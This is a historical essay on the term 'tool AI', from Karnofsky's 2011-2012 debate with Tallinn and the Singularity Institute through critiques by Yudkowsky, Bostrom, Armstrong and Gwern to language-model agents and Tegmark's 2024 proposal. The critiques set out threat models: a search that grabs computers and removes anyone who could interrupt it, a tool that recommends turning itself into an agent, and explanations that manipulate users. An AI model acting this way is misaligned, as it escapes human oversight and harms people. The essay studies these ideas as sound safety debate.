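# "Tool AI": the history of the term and its several meanings

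## Karnofsky's proposal of 2011 and 2012

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that works out an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. The term usually refers to very capable systems that could act on their own if their makers let them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought it into the debate about the risks of AI in May 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small research group since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Later authors have used the term for rather different things.

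### What the Singularity Institute expected

The Institute worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines this as skill at intellectual tasks across at least the human range, as opposed to "narrow" AI, which is skilled only at certain tasks. The Institute expected AGI to be an agent, a system that chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal. It also expected the goal to take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and the agent would try to maximize that score. For example, a delivery robot scored on parcels delivered per hour would choose its routes, and anything else within its power, by their effect on that number.

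In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) summarised the Institute's reasoning as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, and people will not be able to stop it from reshaping the world to raise its score. Human values are a tiny subset of possible values, so a function written without great care will not match them, and this could end humanity. The Institute therefore wanted a theory of "Friendliness" that developers could use to write a function compatible with what people want.

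Karnofsky approached the subject as a charity evaluator. GiveWell (2010) had published his view that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. When GiveWell interviewed the Institute's representatives in February 2011, they named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of their most impressive supporters (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, found none, and became a donor.

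### The "Google Maps AGI" of 2011

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011 and continued by email until 24 June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the line. During the call, Karnofsky asked why, if people can design a computer to calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, they could not design it to report the results and do nothing else. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself might be dangerous, since a powerful system could turn the planet into computing hardware to get or check its answer.

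Karnofsky replied by email with a comparison to arithmetic. Once people worked out how to make computers do sums, computers surpassed them almost immediately, without having to rewrite their own code. He suggested that a good enough understanding of how to turn data into predictions might let computers surpass people at prediction in the same way. Tallinn admitted that he had not considered this scenario.

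On 15 May Karnofsky came up with the example that lasted, Google Maps. A user enters a destination, and the program returns directions and a map of the route but does not drive the car. If the route looks wrong, the user adds a constraint or corrects the destination. The two men took the name "Google Maps AGI", or GMAGI, from this example.

Three days later Karnofsky sent Tallinn a few lines of pseudocode, a program sketched in rough form. Line by line, it works like this:

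1. Read the user's request and build a utility function from it, so that outcomes score highly if they give the user what he or she asked for. Karnofsky required only a human level of understanding here.
2. Take an action from a fixed list of possible actions and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data. The data set is larger than any person could process. The prediction function is a human-quality method of getting from data to predictions, running on better hardware.
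3. Score the predicted outcome with the utility function.
4. If the score beats the best one so far, keep this action as the leader. Then go back for the next action.
5. When the list runs out, report the leader. The report breaks the action into its parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

If *f* is the prediction function, *U* the utility function and *D* the data, the program finds the action *a* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) and displays it.

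The sketch includes a utility function, which looks odd in a design meant as an alternative to agents that have them. Unlike those agents, the program only uses the score to rank a list and then stops, with no instruction to bring about the best outcome.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would need to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn named the same one. Tallinn later complained that it had become a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky saw it as a formula that takes an action and some data and returns a prediction, and he argued that people can foresee the consequences of an action without performing it. The sketch cannot settle the disagreement because it does not specify how the prediction function would work.

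Tallinn also pointed out that someone could easily turn the system into an agent. A trivial outer program could repeatedly ask it which packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send them. Karnofsky granted that this would probably work. He had already conceded that the system would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. Even in 2011, then, he thought its safety depended on who used it. He feared a malicious owner more than a runaway program, because someone who switched on such a system a day before anyone else could use it to design superweapons and take control of the world. He thought it would be safe in the hands of a well-meaning user who accepted checks and balances.

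Tallinn and Karnofsky did not reach agreement. Tallinn suspected that the GMAGI was either narrow AI or an oracle in disguise. He understood Karnofsky to believe that the first AGI would be a GMAGI, would have no side effects, and would never be used to build another kind of AGI. He gave this scenario a probability of less than 10%, and probably less than 1% on further evidence. Karnofsky did not quite accept that description of his view. He thought a GMAGI was by far the most likely form for AGI to take, but he thought it even more likely that narrow AI would make the Institute's work obsolete before any AGI arrived.

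### The definition of May 2012

A year later Karnofsky published his full assessment of the Institute on LessWrong, a forum where many of its supporters wrote. One of his three main objections was that the Institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

In Karnofsky's definition, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, giving A, its probable intermediate outcomes, and other actions that scored well. An agent executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose either step, and Karnofsky called the two settings "tool mode" and "agent mode".

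Suppose a driver wants to cross a city quickly. P is a short journey, and D is a road map with this morning's traffic. The program predicts 31 minutes by the ring road, 34 by the bridge and 45 through the old town. In tool mode, it displays all three routes with the ring road at the top. The ring road has a toll, so when the driver rules out tolls, the program puts the bridge first. In agent mode, the same program, installed in a self-driving car, starts driving the car along the ring road.

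Suppose that workmen closed the ring road overnight and the data do not show it. Both modes make the same mistake, since they share the calculation. In agent mode the car drives to the barrier. In tool mode the mistaken route appears on a screen first, where the driver can catch the error, but only if they have heard about the closure.

### The case for tools

Karnofsky argued from the software of the day. Google Search, Apple's assistant Siri and the chess program Rybka all worked more or less as Google Maps did. IBM's Watson ran in agent mode when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. Since practically all software can run as a tool, and usually does, Karnofsky thought that people should expect AGI to be a tool by default, and that those who expect an agent should explain why. He had looked for an explanation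 in the literature that the Institute's supporters recommended to him, and thought that it assumed an AGI would be an agent without arguing for it. Omohundro's 2008 paper on the goals an AGI is likely to have, for example, included goals in its definition of AI. The closest to an answer was *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay by the Institute's researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought it did not address the analogy with existing software.

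He also suspected, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any of them out. If so, programmers can replace the instruction to execute an action with one to display it. He asked the Institute what route to AGI would let developers design a utility function deliberately and transparently, as its own plan required, but not let them replace "execute" with "display". A copied and enhanced human mind might have no tool mode, but nobody could write a Friendly utility function into it either. This is a strong argument against the Institute's programme as it stood in 2012, but it has much less force for systems whose inner workings nobody designed by hand.

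Karnofsky also argued that a tool AGI, like Google Maps, would have no score of its own that it could raise by tricking the user. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but with no "want" behind the ranking, there would be no reason to expect it to mislead anyone on purpose. For this reason, he distinguished tools from "oracle AI", the question-answering AI that others had pictured as an agent locked in a box.

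Karnofsky also argued that a tool AGI could help the Institute solve the problem of Friendliness. He imagined the Institute launching an agent with a utility function that it believed to be Friendly, after 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one would first be tested when it was too late to change anything. With a tool AGI, people could examine its reasoning and predictions, and could try out a proposed utility function before any agent ran on it. He thought this might help so much that all earlier work on Friendliness would become irrelevant. He did not rule out agents, but he wanted people to have tools first and to build any agent with their help.

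### His answers to three objections

Many of the people Karnofsky had talked to expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own source code, and expected such a program to become an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. Self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" in software so far, and a process of self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. He also expected the ability to self-improve to arrive late, as he had argued at more length in the emails of 2011. A program can learn chess by trial and error because programmers can simulate chess exactly, but to learn general intelligence that way it would seem to need a perfect simulation of the world. The human method of prediction had developed through millions of years of trial and error. Tallinn countered that evolution had selected for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking,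 and had worked with poor materials, so the first AGI would find plenty of easy improvements. Karnofsky conceded that it might, but argued that anyone with so powerful a system would ask it for weapons or medicines first and would have little reason to let it rewrite its own code.

Another objection was that a system may have to collect information to score its options well, and collecting information is an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool, by his definition, takes its data D as fixed, and if more data would help, it can display what to collect and why. He did allow a tool a few safe, predetermined actions, such as querying Google, and more freedom over time as people learned which of their own checks they could safely skip in each domain. That is a sensible way to run software, but it means a tool can gain some of an agent's independence in small steps, each of which looks reasonable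 to the people who approve it.

Some had told Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun rival teams. He did not really dispute this. He replied that a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This works as a reason not to fund the Institute, but it does not show that people would keep using tools when their competitors had agents.

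Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft. He thought the part on tool AI was mistaken, but agreed that the Institute had not written a clear answer to it.

### Dating the term

The Institute itself had used similar terms before Karnofsky's essay. Its article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) contrasted "tool-level AIs" with "true minds". A tool-level AI merely stores facts, such as that the sky is blue, and its programmers correct errors by editing what is stored. A true mind would treat what its programmers type as evidence, and could revise its beliefs when they admitted a mistake. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "tool-level" for one kind of AI below human ability. In both texts the term marks a low stage of development, whereas Karnofsky used "tool" for a way of running a system, however intelligent the system might be.

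Karnofsky's idea of tool AI goes back to May 2011, but his emails with Jaan Tallinn never use the term. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a long essay against the proposal, Gwern says that "tool mode" or "tool AGI" "apparently" came from a discussion in July 2011. He also dates Karnofsky's 2012 essay to May 2013, a year too late. The July date may be right, but in a 2011 LessWrong thread about the emails, *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, commenters used "GMAGI" and "Oracle AI", never "tool mode".

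LessWrong's *Tool AI* gives a secure date of 11 May 2012 for Karnofsky's essay. The term caught on quickly. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, published on 12 June, treated "Google Maps AGI" and "tool AI" as two names for the same thing. Five days later, LessWrong's wiki (2012) had an entry on tool AI that credited Karnofsky with coining the term.

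## The critics: Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Gwern

Karnofsky had defined a tool as a program that calculates the best action and displays it, leaving a person to carry it out. His main critics each restated the idea in their own terms before criticizing it, and their versions differ enough that an argument against one may not apply to another.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky called the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", a system that makes plans and reports them but does not rewrite its own code. This is close to the pseudocode of 2011, although Karnofsky had tried to keep tools and oracles apart. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the tool a fourth type of advanced AI, alongside the oracle, the genie and the sovereign. As Katja Grace summarised the other three in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an oracle only answers questions,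 a genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign pursues broad aims without waiting for orders. Bostrom defined a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". This defines a tool by how people design it, whereas Karnofsky had defined it by what happens to its output. In a 2016 essay that he later revised, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern used the term more narrowly, for AI that only predicts and classifies. Such a system might estimate which chemical structures would make useful drugs, and doctors would then run the trials.

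### Explaining a plan to the user

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky's pseudocode was short because it left out the hard parts. He called four components "magical", a term of art for parts whose workings nobody has specified. The program must understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict an action's results, find a good plan without trying every possible action, and explain the plan to the user.

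On planning, Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not check every route. It has to use shortcuts, and the fastest ones don't guarantee finding the best route. The Rubik's Cube is a harder case. A computer can work out exactly what any sequence of moves does, yet by Yudkowsky's account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Nobody could have found those solutions by running the brain's way of planning on faster hardware, which is roughly what Karnofsky had proposed for his prediction function. People had to invent a better algorithm, and a tool that planned better than humanity would also have to do original computer science. This is a good objection to the 2011 sketch, but it does not show that the tool would be an agent. Yudkowsky noted that people had done this kind of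 computer science without being self-modifying.

Yudkowsky also worried about explanation. The chess computer Deep Blue can tell a player to move a pawn, but the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. He used an example from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur, to argue that telling a program to prefer plans the user can understand could still go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will die soon, unavoidably, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

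In this example the program is scored on the accuracy of its explanations. Yudkowsky did not think scoring it on something else would be safer. A program scored only on good outcomes might tell the user something false if that would lead to a good outcome, and a program scored on the user's happiness might persuade the user to take drugs.

All these failures depend on a program that chooses its words by predicting their effect on the reader. Karnofsky had instead proposed a program that uses the score to rank actions and a separate routine that displays the ranking. He made this explicit in the comments under Yudkowsky's post, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Programmers with a workable approximation of AIXI could have it compute the best policy, then use a fixed algorithm with no utility function to print the policy and answer questions such as "What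 will be its effect on X?" The program would contain no procedure for carrying anything out. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and carry it out by other means. They would automate more only after many rounds of this. Karnofsky thought this would work better than developing a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI, because people could learn from experiments.

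Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not represent the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind, because it predicts and optimises only its own sense data. He also doubted that a fixed routine could explain a plan. Suppose a program has two plans for getting someone's grandmother out of a burning house, and one destroys her music collection. To single out this loss, the routine needs information that the music matters. If it lists every consequence instead, the list will be too long to read.

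Karnofsky accepted that these problems sounded hard, but he said that ordinary programmers had repeatedly solved them. For example, he couldn't understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but he could read the route on the map. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms and that its recommendations would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for seeing why it made its recommendations. He asked for examples of existing software that had needed a proof of safety before anyone ran it, and another commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation.

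Neither man had shown how a general system would explain an unfamiliar plan. But Yudkowsky had a strong answer to Karnofsky's claim that a tool might make earlier work on Friendliness irrelevant. He would have wanted mostly the same team to build a safe tool, because the program would still have to model its user and the world correctly.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, took the problem of explanation further. *Tools versus agents* (2012) imagines an AI asked to prevent human suffering. In the simple version, it offers two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases, and people pick the second. Armstrong expected page after page of ways to kill or lobotomise everyone instead, and perhaps no acceptable plan. That would still be useful, since people could correct the program and try again. But real plans would read more like "fund that research lab, send this email to this politician"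 than plainly labelled outcomes, and people would need a summary to know where the steps led.

Armstrong therefore thought that the ability to summarise was nearly the whole problem. If the test of a good summary is that people in the future will agree with it, the plan that scores best might be to rewire those people's minds so that they agree. People could not choose the test by comparing sample summaries either, because they would not know what the summaries left out. They could train the program on toy problems and make spot checks, but Armstrong considered this weak protection. He judged a tool slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

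Several of his readers objected that he had changed the proposal. One suspected that Karnofsky had imagined a more transparent and much less powerful system. Another pointed out that a tool only reports which plans would maximise *P*, and does not try to produce output that maximises it.

Grace developed a similar point in an online reading group she ran on Bostrom's book. A program can search for a plan that would produce many paperclips if the user followed it, or for a message that will lead to many paperclips once the user has read it. Suppose one plan would yield 1,000 paperclips but sounds so alarming that users would follow it only 1% of the time. Another would yield 600 and sounds pleasant, and users would follow it 90% of the time. A search over plans ranks the alarming one first, though users would almost always reject it. A search over messages multiplies each yield by the chance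 that the user complies, which gives 10 paperclips for the first plan and 540 for the second, so it recommends the second. If new wording made the alarming plan sound harmless, so that users followed it 80% of the time, the expected yield would rise to 800 and the search would select that wording.

So, as Karnofsky had claimed, a program that searches over plans has no incentive to deceive. Grace still saw a danger that users would fail to notice some perverse result of following the instructions. This part of Armstrong's objection survives, because a harmful plan can get past its readers by being long and technical, without any attempt to hide the harm.

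### Danger inside the search

Bostrom described the proposal he was attacking as a call for "regular software that simply does what it is programmed to do". He replied that nobody could write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, because it would take too long and the tasks would change in the meantime. There would therefore be great demand for software that learns new tasks by itself. This objection doesn't apply to Karnofsky, whose tool was an AGI from the start. Bostrom's argument about search is more relevant to him.

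Gwern quotes this argument at length. A programmer writes a formal test of success and has software search for a solution that passes. Bostrom saw two dangers. First, the search might return a solution that passes the test but is terrible. Asked for the surest way to end traffic deaths in a city, for instance, the software might propose emptying the city. Second, the search itself could do harm, because sophisticated software may plan its own search, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. The plan most likely to find an answer in time might begin with taking over more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. If the software carries out that plan, the disaster happens before it returns an answer.

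The danger of a terrible solution applies fully to Karnofsky's tool, which also searches for whatever scores highest. His only safeguard is the person who reads the result, so this objection leads back to Armstrong's. The danger during the search requires that the program be able to act on the world as it works. Karnofsky's definition rules this out by fixing the data in advance and displaying the result, but he also allowed tools to make some queries of their own, and more as trust grew. Bostrom's argument is a good reason to watch that allowance closely, but it does not show that thinking about a plan leads to carrying it out.

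Bostrom concluded that if agent-like behaviour may emerge from a powerful tool by accident, it would be better to design an agent in the first place. Programmers could then "more easily see what criteria will end up determining the system's output". This follows if programmers write the criteria themselves, but it is much less clear for a system that acquires its goals in training, because nobody can tell from the design what those goals are, whether the system is called a tool or an agent.

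Grace also questioned the assumption that a powerful tool must search for plans. A user could tell a program about an intended action, and the program could describe the main consequences. It would choose its descriptions for accuracy, regardless of their effect on the world. One member of her group added that he could pause an ordinary constraint solver, a program that finds solutions meeting fixed conditions, and predict its next steps exactly. He thought that only opaque methods, such as neural networks, could produce an agent in the middle of a search.

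Armstrong made a separate argument about search in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan might also do this less openly, by converting the tool as a side effect of something complicated, or by getting people to keep coming back for advice and follow it every time.

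This danger comes from the program's recommendation, which a person still has to accept, whereas Bostrom's second danger requires the program itself to act. A commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not propose an agent that goes on forever. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still be to build an agent. Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than an earlier one he had modelled it on. How strong it is depends on which actions the tool may consider. With Karnofsky's fixed list, programmers could leave out "turn me into an agent", but they would have more trouble leaving out every plan that has the same effect.

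### The cost of keeping people involved

Karnofsky argued that AGI would probably be a tool because nearly all software already was. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had noticed only the software that interacts with people. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix and stability control without waiting for a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In most such cases, getting human advice takes too much time or effort, or improves the decision too little. Each of these programs could be rewritten to display its decision instead of acting on it, so Karnofsky is mostly right that software *can* run as a tool, but a stability control system that only displayed suggestions would be useless in a skid.

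Gwern used Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, to turn this into a general economic argument. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the time. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a person spends 30 minutes reviewing each decision and the program spends 30 minutes computing it. Then *p* is one half, so even an infinitely fast program can only double the rate, from one decision an hour to two. Gwern also says that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The exact figure is about 11%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

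The pressure to remove the reviewer grows as the program improves. Once the program needs only one minute for its part of the work, dropping the 30-minute review makes the process 31 times faster. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games, and people now mostly prepare the openings.

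His business example is YouTube, which switched from a system that predicted the next video to one that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. According to the work's lead author, this was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. *AI may pursue goals*, a later introduction to the subject on LessWrong, makes the same case and reports that keeping people in the loop already reduces efficiency in some medical tasks.

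Gwern accepted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking might slow or stop the adoption of agents. His argument still seriously weakens the claim that tools will be the default. It bears less on Karnofsky's claim that a tool would be safer, and Karnofsky had never denied that some people would build agents anyway.

### Whether agents are also more intelligent

Gwern's more original claim was that agents will be better than tools even at prediction, because learning goes faster when the learner can choose what to learn from. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is labelled "low" or "high", and a program has to find the point where the label changes. If the numbers are picked at random, the program needs on the order of 1,000 labelled examples to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it can choose the numbers, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining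 interval each time, so ten examples are enough. Gwern cites the general result that, for toy problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

He found choices of this kind at every level of machine learning. A neural network can choose which parts of an image to examine closely and how long to keep computing. During training, one program can select the most informative examples, and another can design the network itself. Programs can also choose experiments in the outside world. If a robot arm is trained only on records of random movements, those records will probably not include a successful grip, so it has to try its best guess and learn from the result. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict the moves in records of human games and then went from professional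 to superhuman level by playing against itself.

These examples count strongly against tool AI in Gwern's sense, a fixed function trained on fixed data, but less strongly against it in Karnofsky's sense. Most of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside the computer, so a program could make them and still display its answer for a person to act on. AlphaGo, for example, could show its move on a screen regardless of how it learned to choose it. Only experiments in the outside world conflict with tool mode, because Karnofsky's tool would have to recommend each experiment and wait for someone to run it. That delay could slow learning considerably in fields that require many trials.

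Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents perform at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool. The set of strategies open to an agent, *A*, therefore includes every strategy in the set open to a tool, *T*, so the best strategy in *A* must be at least as good as the best in *T*. The agent can perform better when actions help, and otherwise the two perform equally well.

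He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting and looks far enough ahead for exploration to pay off. He adds that someone might accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents end up equally intelligent. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show which one a developer with a fixed budget could train sooner. It also measures only performance. The larger set contains more ways to do harm as well as more ways to do well, and the risk of harm was Karnofsky's reason for preferring the smaller set.

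Gwern disputed that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example, is just a tool. Drivers follow its directions and so change the traffic, and the service then learns from the new traffic. Its owner presumably also tests different versions on users to increase usage and advertising revenue. Gwern suggests that it may be a "secret agent", though he is not certain how far the comparison holds. Whether Google Maps is a tool depends on what counts as the system. The routine that ranks routes for one driver is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, while the whole service, including its owner and millions of users, is a loop that acts on the roads and adjusts to the results.

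### Karnofsky's change of mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, and he had come to see AI risk as an outstanding cause for donors. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) he recalled wondering for years why so few people with relevant expertise shared the Institute's worries. He had guessed that the experts had good reasons, and that the difference between tools and agents was likely one of them.

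He gave the details in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's questions and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. When Bostrom's book came out, he saw no AI researcher respond to it by drawing a distinction like his, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered. The lack of such responses is indirect evidence, since researchers who had not thought about the risks would not have thought about tools either.

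His technical reason was better. He had always recognised that agents might be easier to build than tools and that readable algorithms might be hard to achieve, but he had thought both unlikely. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning changed his mind. He now thought reinforcement learning might make it "much easier and faster" to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and both methods made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answer. He still saw some potential in the approach, but thought it more likely than before that nobody could make it work. He did not say that a working tool would be dangerous, as Yudkowsky and Armstrong had argued, or that it would turn into an agent.

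## Language models and the Future of Life Institute's revival of the term

Karnofsky lost confidence in tool AI in 2016 partly because reinforcement learning seemed to favour agents. The systems that brought AI to the general public a few years later started from a different method. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), learns mostly by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, and it answers a question by predicting the text that would follow it. People who remembered the 2012 argument disagreed about which side this had proved right.

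### Whether a text predictor is a tool

On its face, a language model is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It can draft an email, but a person has to send it. It stops after answering. When a model is trained to predict existing text, its score depends only on how well it predicts, so nothing it might do to the outside world would raise the score.

A language model could still be seen as an agent for two reasons. First, people wrote the text it was trained on, and most of them had goals. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that a model that predicts their words well must also model their goals, and so in effect simulates goal-directed behaviour. Second, anyone can run the model in a loop. To repair a faulty program, for example, a few lines of ordinary code can prompt the model for the next command, run it, add the result to the earlier text, and prompt the model again.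 The model still only outputs text, but nobody reads the text before it takes effect. Tallinn had described a similar outer program in 2011. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, and one LessWrong commenter recalled that within a few weeks someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous.

That commenter was replying to a sceptic who had almost accepted the argument that tools become agents, but now thought that language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency". As far as the sceptic could tell, no alignment theorist had predicted such a gap between intelligence and agency. The commenter replied that the models had plenty of agency, since they had learned by imitating records of agents, wrote plans without being asked, and could usefully control robots with no further training. The sceptic conceded that a model will use whatever tools people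 give it, but saw no drive in it to change the world to its liking.

They were partly talking about different things, since one meant the ability to carry out a plan and the other meant having a goal that lasts beyond the prompt. Karnofsky's definition depends only on what happens to the output. By that test, the same model is in tool mode in a chat window and in agent mode when it runs in a loop. His pseudocode had a line that ranked the options, though, and nobody can find the equivalent in a neural network.

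Eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, people on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether his prediction had been right. One thought the tool and agent camps had both been fairly wrong. AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected, but this writer was surprised that it was also "extremely non-agentic". After rereading Karnofsky, the same writer decided that he had mostly argued against the view that AI must be an agent, and that this narrower claim fitted the world of the time. Another participant thought AI was plainly heading towards the agents MIRI had feared. This participant would admit to having been very wrong if the most general systems were still "basically autocomplete" in five years, unable to take long series of actions without people, and nobody had coordinated to hold them back.

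Gwern had already looked back on his own essay, about nine and a half years after Karnofsky's. He thought events had confirmed his prediction that promises to keep people in control of military drones would collapse within years. He said that if he were rewriting the essay, he would put more weight on what GPT-3 and similar models had shown about the "very slippery and unprincipled line between tool AIs and agent AIs". He compared agency to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any computation, which often appears in systems whose designers never intended it. If agency is similar, builders cannot assume a system lacks it just because they did not design it in.

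This goes further than his 2016 economic argument, which was about why people would choose to build agents. It also weakens Bostrom's definition of a tool as a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour, because it is hard to predict what a language model will do from its design. It weakens Karnofsky's definition less, since a person can still refuse to connect the model's output to anything.

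The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagreed with Gwern about where an AI system's intelligence comes from. He accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he did not think people must always stay in the loop. But he thought it hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a model to make predictions on static data. He called the resulting model an "intelligence forklift". By his account, training this predictor took 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, and a light "adapter" trained afterwards turned it into a chatbot. He therefore expected tools and agents to specialise, with reinforcement learning used for agents and a large predictor supplying most of their intelligence.

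This is a good answer to Gwern's claim that agents will be more intelligent because they choose what to learn from. GPT-3.5 learned nearly everything it knew from text it did not choose. But the proportion of computation used in a stage of training doesn't measure how much that stage affects behaviour. If a thousandth of the training is enough to turn a predictor into an agent, someone worried about what the model does has little reason to be reassured that it began as a harmless predictor. The figure also describes only one model, from 2022. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

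### Agents in late 2026

By late 2026, leading models routinely work as agents. The evaluation organisation METR measures them by their "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development. In METR's original plot, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months. The updated plot adds far longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

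The pace of growth is more certain than the length of any one model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as different people's times typically vary. A measured horizon of 10 hours might then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

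METR found the models weaker at work that calls for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations for AI systems, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Newsroom America reports that they were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The agents of 2026 are therefore much better at finishing a long task than at some of the work of deciding which tasks are worth doing, so a person who sets the goal still contributes something. Karnofsky had a larger role in mind, in which the user approved the plan before anything happened.

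Tool AI has failed as a forecast of how people would use the most capable software. The participant on the Effective Altruism Forum who expected this also wrote that "coordination is needed to not build agents". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, took up the term to argue for that sort of coordination.

### Tegmark's controllable tools

In October 2024, Tegmark, the institute's president, published *The Hopium Wars*, which attacked the "entente" strategy. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use its lead to win over the rest of the world. Dario Amodei, who had listened in on the 2011 telephone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn, was one of its advocates. Tegmark thought the strategy amounted to a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better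 off than the loser, but he expected both sides to lose control if either built AGI before anyone knew how to control it.

As an alternative, Tegmark proposed going "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defined as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". His examples included medicine, energy technology, education, autonomous driving and today's military AI. He counted military AI as a tool because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. A self-driving car, however, is a clear example of Karnofsky's agent mode, because Karnofsky's test was whether a person carries out the action, while Tegmark's was whether people can control the system.

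Tegmark's plan was for each country to set binding safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft, with light rules for low-risk tools and strict ones for dangerous tools. The standards would be quantitative, like the rule that a jet engine must fail less than once in a million hours, and developers would have to provide a comparable figure before deploying an AGI. Nobody can do so yet, so AGI would stay off the market, like a drug that has not passed its trials. He would also restrict the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI. Companies would have a reason to work on control because they could profit greatly from solving it. He expected the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonise them, and then press other countries to follow.

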